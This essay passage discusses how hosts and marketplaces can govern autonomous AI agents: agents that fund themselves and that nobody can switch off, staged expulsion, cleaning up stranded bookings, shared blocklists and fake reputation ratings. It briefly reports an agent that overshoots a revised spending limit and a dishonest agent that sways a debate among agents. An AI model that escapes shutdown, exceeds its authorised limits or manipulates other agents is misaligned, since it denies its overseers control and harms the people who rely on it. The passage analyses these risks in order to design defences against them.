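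An agent without a sponsor also has to pay its own running costs. In *OpenLife* (2026), an experiment with agents that ran for months, no agent earned money outside the researchers' assigned tasks until day 85, when a stranger bought one agent's book of essays for $5. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, also found limited evidence that agents could support themselves for long, although they consider self-supporting agents a near-term possibility. Agents are becoming more capable and cheaper to run, so lack of money may not limit them much longer.

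A shop can refuse an agent that nobody can switch off, just as it can refuse any other agent, but it has nobody to ask for a recall or to sue. It could reasonably require a person or company it can reach to sponsor the agent and pay its deposit. Hu and Rong add that these agents depend on token markets and on whoever supplies their computing, so economic pressure may work where a direct order would not.

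Hosts will probably meet more agents whose operators have disappeared. A start-up may go bankrupt after paying for another month of cloud computing, or a user may die while a subscription keeps renewing. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* speculates about what happens to agents after the people behind them die. A host can prepare by letting every admission lapse unless a person renews it, perhaps every 90 days.

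### Services and purchases left stranded

In March 2016 the programmer Azer Koçulu withdrew more than 250 small pieces of free software from npm, the main library of shared JavaScript code, after npm gave the name of one of them to a company. Another of the withdrawn pieces, left-pad, was 11 lines long and added characters to the start of a piece of text. Thousands of projects depended on it, often through other software, and their developers couldn't build them without it. npm restored left-pad after about two and a half hours and later made it harder to withdraw software that other projects use.

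Koçulu withdrew the code himself, but expelling a popular agent could have the same effect. If 40 travel agents rely on one hotel-booking agent, a hotel that expels it turns away the customers of all 40 and may not know the travel agents exist.

Browser makers faced a larger version of this problem in 2017, when they lost confidence in Symantec, one of the biggest issuers of website certificates. Google put the number of suspect certificates at 30,000 or more, while Symantec admitted to 127. Rejecting every Symantec certificate at once would have cut people off from a large share of the web. Chrome instead rejected the older ones in April 2018 and the rest that October, which gave website owners about a year's notice. More than 1% of the million most popular websites still hadn't switched by October, and Mozilla postponed rejecting the remaining certificates in Firefox.

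A host can withdraw an agent in stages too, if the danger isn't urgent. It could refuse new bookings immediately, let the agent look after existing ones for a week, and ask the operator to warn the services that use the agent. In an emergency, such as a stolen key, the host has to give users another way to finish what their agents started.

An agent's permission can be withdrawn in the middle of a deal. Reid and colleagues imagine a company that authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware, then corrects the limit to $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its limit only at the beginning, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. Reid and colleagues suggest that both sides confirm the terms immediately before committing and have a short period to cancel.

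The right way to clean up depends on how far the agent had got. The table applies this to the hotel.

| When the hotel expels the agent | What remains | What the hotel can do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has only searched | Nothing | Refuse further requests |
| It has reserved a room but not paid | A room that nobody else can book | Ask the guest to confirm within an hour, then release the room |
| It has paid but received no confirmation | A guest who has paid but has no proof | Complete the booking and write to the guest directly |
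| It has cancelled a booking, and the refund is due | Money that belongs to the guest | Refund the original card without involving the agent |
| It has bought a flight elsewhere and still needs the room | A traveller with nowhere to stay | Let the guest book in person at the price already offered |

The hotel shouldn't simply reverse everything the agent did that day. In the last row, the hotel can't cancel the flight, and the guest may lose far more than the price of the room.

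Expulsion also sends customers elsewhere, possibly all at once. If a marketplace expels an operator with a million users, their agents may turn to the next-cheapest seller within minutes. Reid and colleagues describe how that seller might respond to the surge by raising prices, which would drive the agents to another seller, and so on. Their real example is the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms helped to briefly wipe about $1 trillion off the value of US shares.

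Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices move too fast. Reid and colleagues found no equivalent for agents that work across many platforms. Nobody has the authority to stop them everywhere or to coordinate undoing what they have done. It is also unclear whether a company that triggered such a halt would be legally protected if the interruption caused losses.

### Shared blocklists

A shop that catches a fraudulent operator could add it to a shared blocklist, and other shops could then refuse it immediately. Without the list, the operator might earn $20 at each of 100 shops before that shop caught it, making $2,000 under a single name.

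The list spreads mistakes just as efficiently. Suppose each of the 100 shops wrongly expels one honest operator in 1,000. If every shop copies every entry, an honest operator has about a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.999^100) of losing access to all of them. If the shops act only on entries that two shops reported independently, the chance falls to about 0.5%.

Independent reports are hard to get. Shops that buy the same fraud filter will make the same mistakes, and Chen and colleagues found that a few filtering companies were behind most refusals of AI agents. A shop may also copy an entry from the list, refuse the agent, and report the refusal as its own finding, which makes one accusation look like two. To prevent this, each entry should name the host that saw the abuse, give the date and the evidence, and expire unless that host renews it.

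On 31 January 2009, a single error in Google's list of harmful websites caused it to warn people for about 40 minutes that practically every search result might harm their computers. An employee updating the list had entered a lone slash, which matches every web address. The mistake was so obvious that Google found it quickly. But if a shared list wrongly named one small operator, nobody except the operator might notice for months.

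Hosts can limit the damage by subscribing to lists from separate organisations and automatically refusing an agent only when the lists agree. If an operator appears on only one list, the host could ask for a larger deposit or prepayment while it investigates.

### False reports

Once hosts act on reports, people have a reason to file false ones. A seller could accuse a rival's agent of fraud, and an expelled operator could accuse the agents that took its place.

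Reviews on ERC-8004 are cheap to fake. Anyone except an agent's owner or operator may rate it, even if they have never dealt with it. Depending on the blockchain, between 98.7% and 100% of ratings came with no evidence of a payment or a task. Xiong and colleagues calculated that one false rating, costing between $0.0027 and $0.055, is usually enough to move an agent's score above or below a threshold of 90. On the cheapest blockchain, the median agent had received $0.70 in payments, 259 times the cost of a false rating there.

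The study also traced the first money each reviewer's account received and flagged groups with a common source, which marked between 59% and 91% of reviewers as probably coordinated. These shares are rough because some reviewers may have been unrelated people who funded their accounts through the same service. Among agents that also had other ratings, ratings from flagged reviewers had raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain. The study did not establish whether anybody lost money as a result.

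Part of the weakness comes from averaging the ratings. If an agent has nine ratings of 95 and a rival adds a zero, the average falls to 85.5, while the median stays at 95. Xiong and colleagues therefore recommend a median or a similar measure. A rival with ten identities could still move the median, so they would also limit each owner's total influence, however many accounts that owner controls. They would also require every rating to refer to a real transaction. A hotel could apply the same rule by ignoring fraud reports that lack a booking or payment record.

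Another of their proposals is a stake that the reporter loses if a dispute shows the report to be false. To deter false reports, the stake must meet a condition like the one for deposits. If getting a rival expelled for a week is worth $500 to a seller, and a reviewer exposes half of all false reports, the stake must exceed $1,000. Hardly anyone would risk that much to report a $300 fraud. The host does better to let a single report start an investigation but not an expulsion. A false report then achieves less, so a much smaller stake is enough.

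Honest victims already have reasons to keep quiet. Friedman and Resnick mention that eBay's founder had to urge users to leave negative comments, apparently because users feared getting them in return. Language models may make this worse when they summarise reports. Reid and colleagues cite evidence that the models give praise too much weight. They also cite an experiment in which one persuasive, dishonest agent joined a debate among agents and cut the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. A host that lets several agents discuss an accusation and vote on it may therefore reward the most confident accuser.
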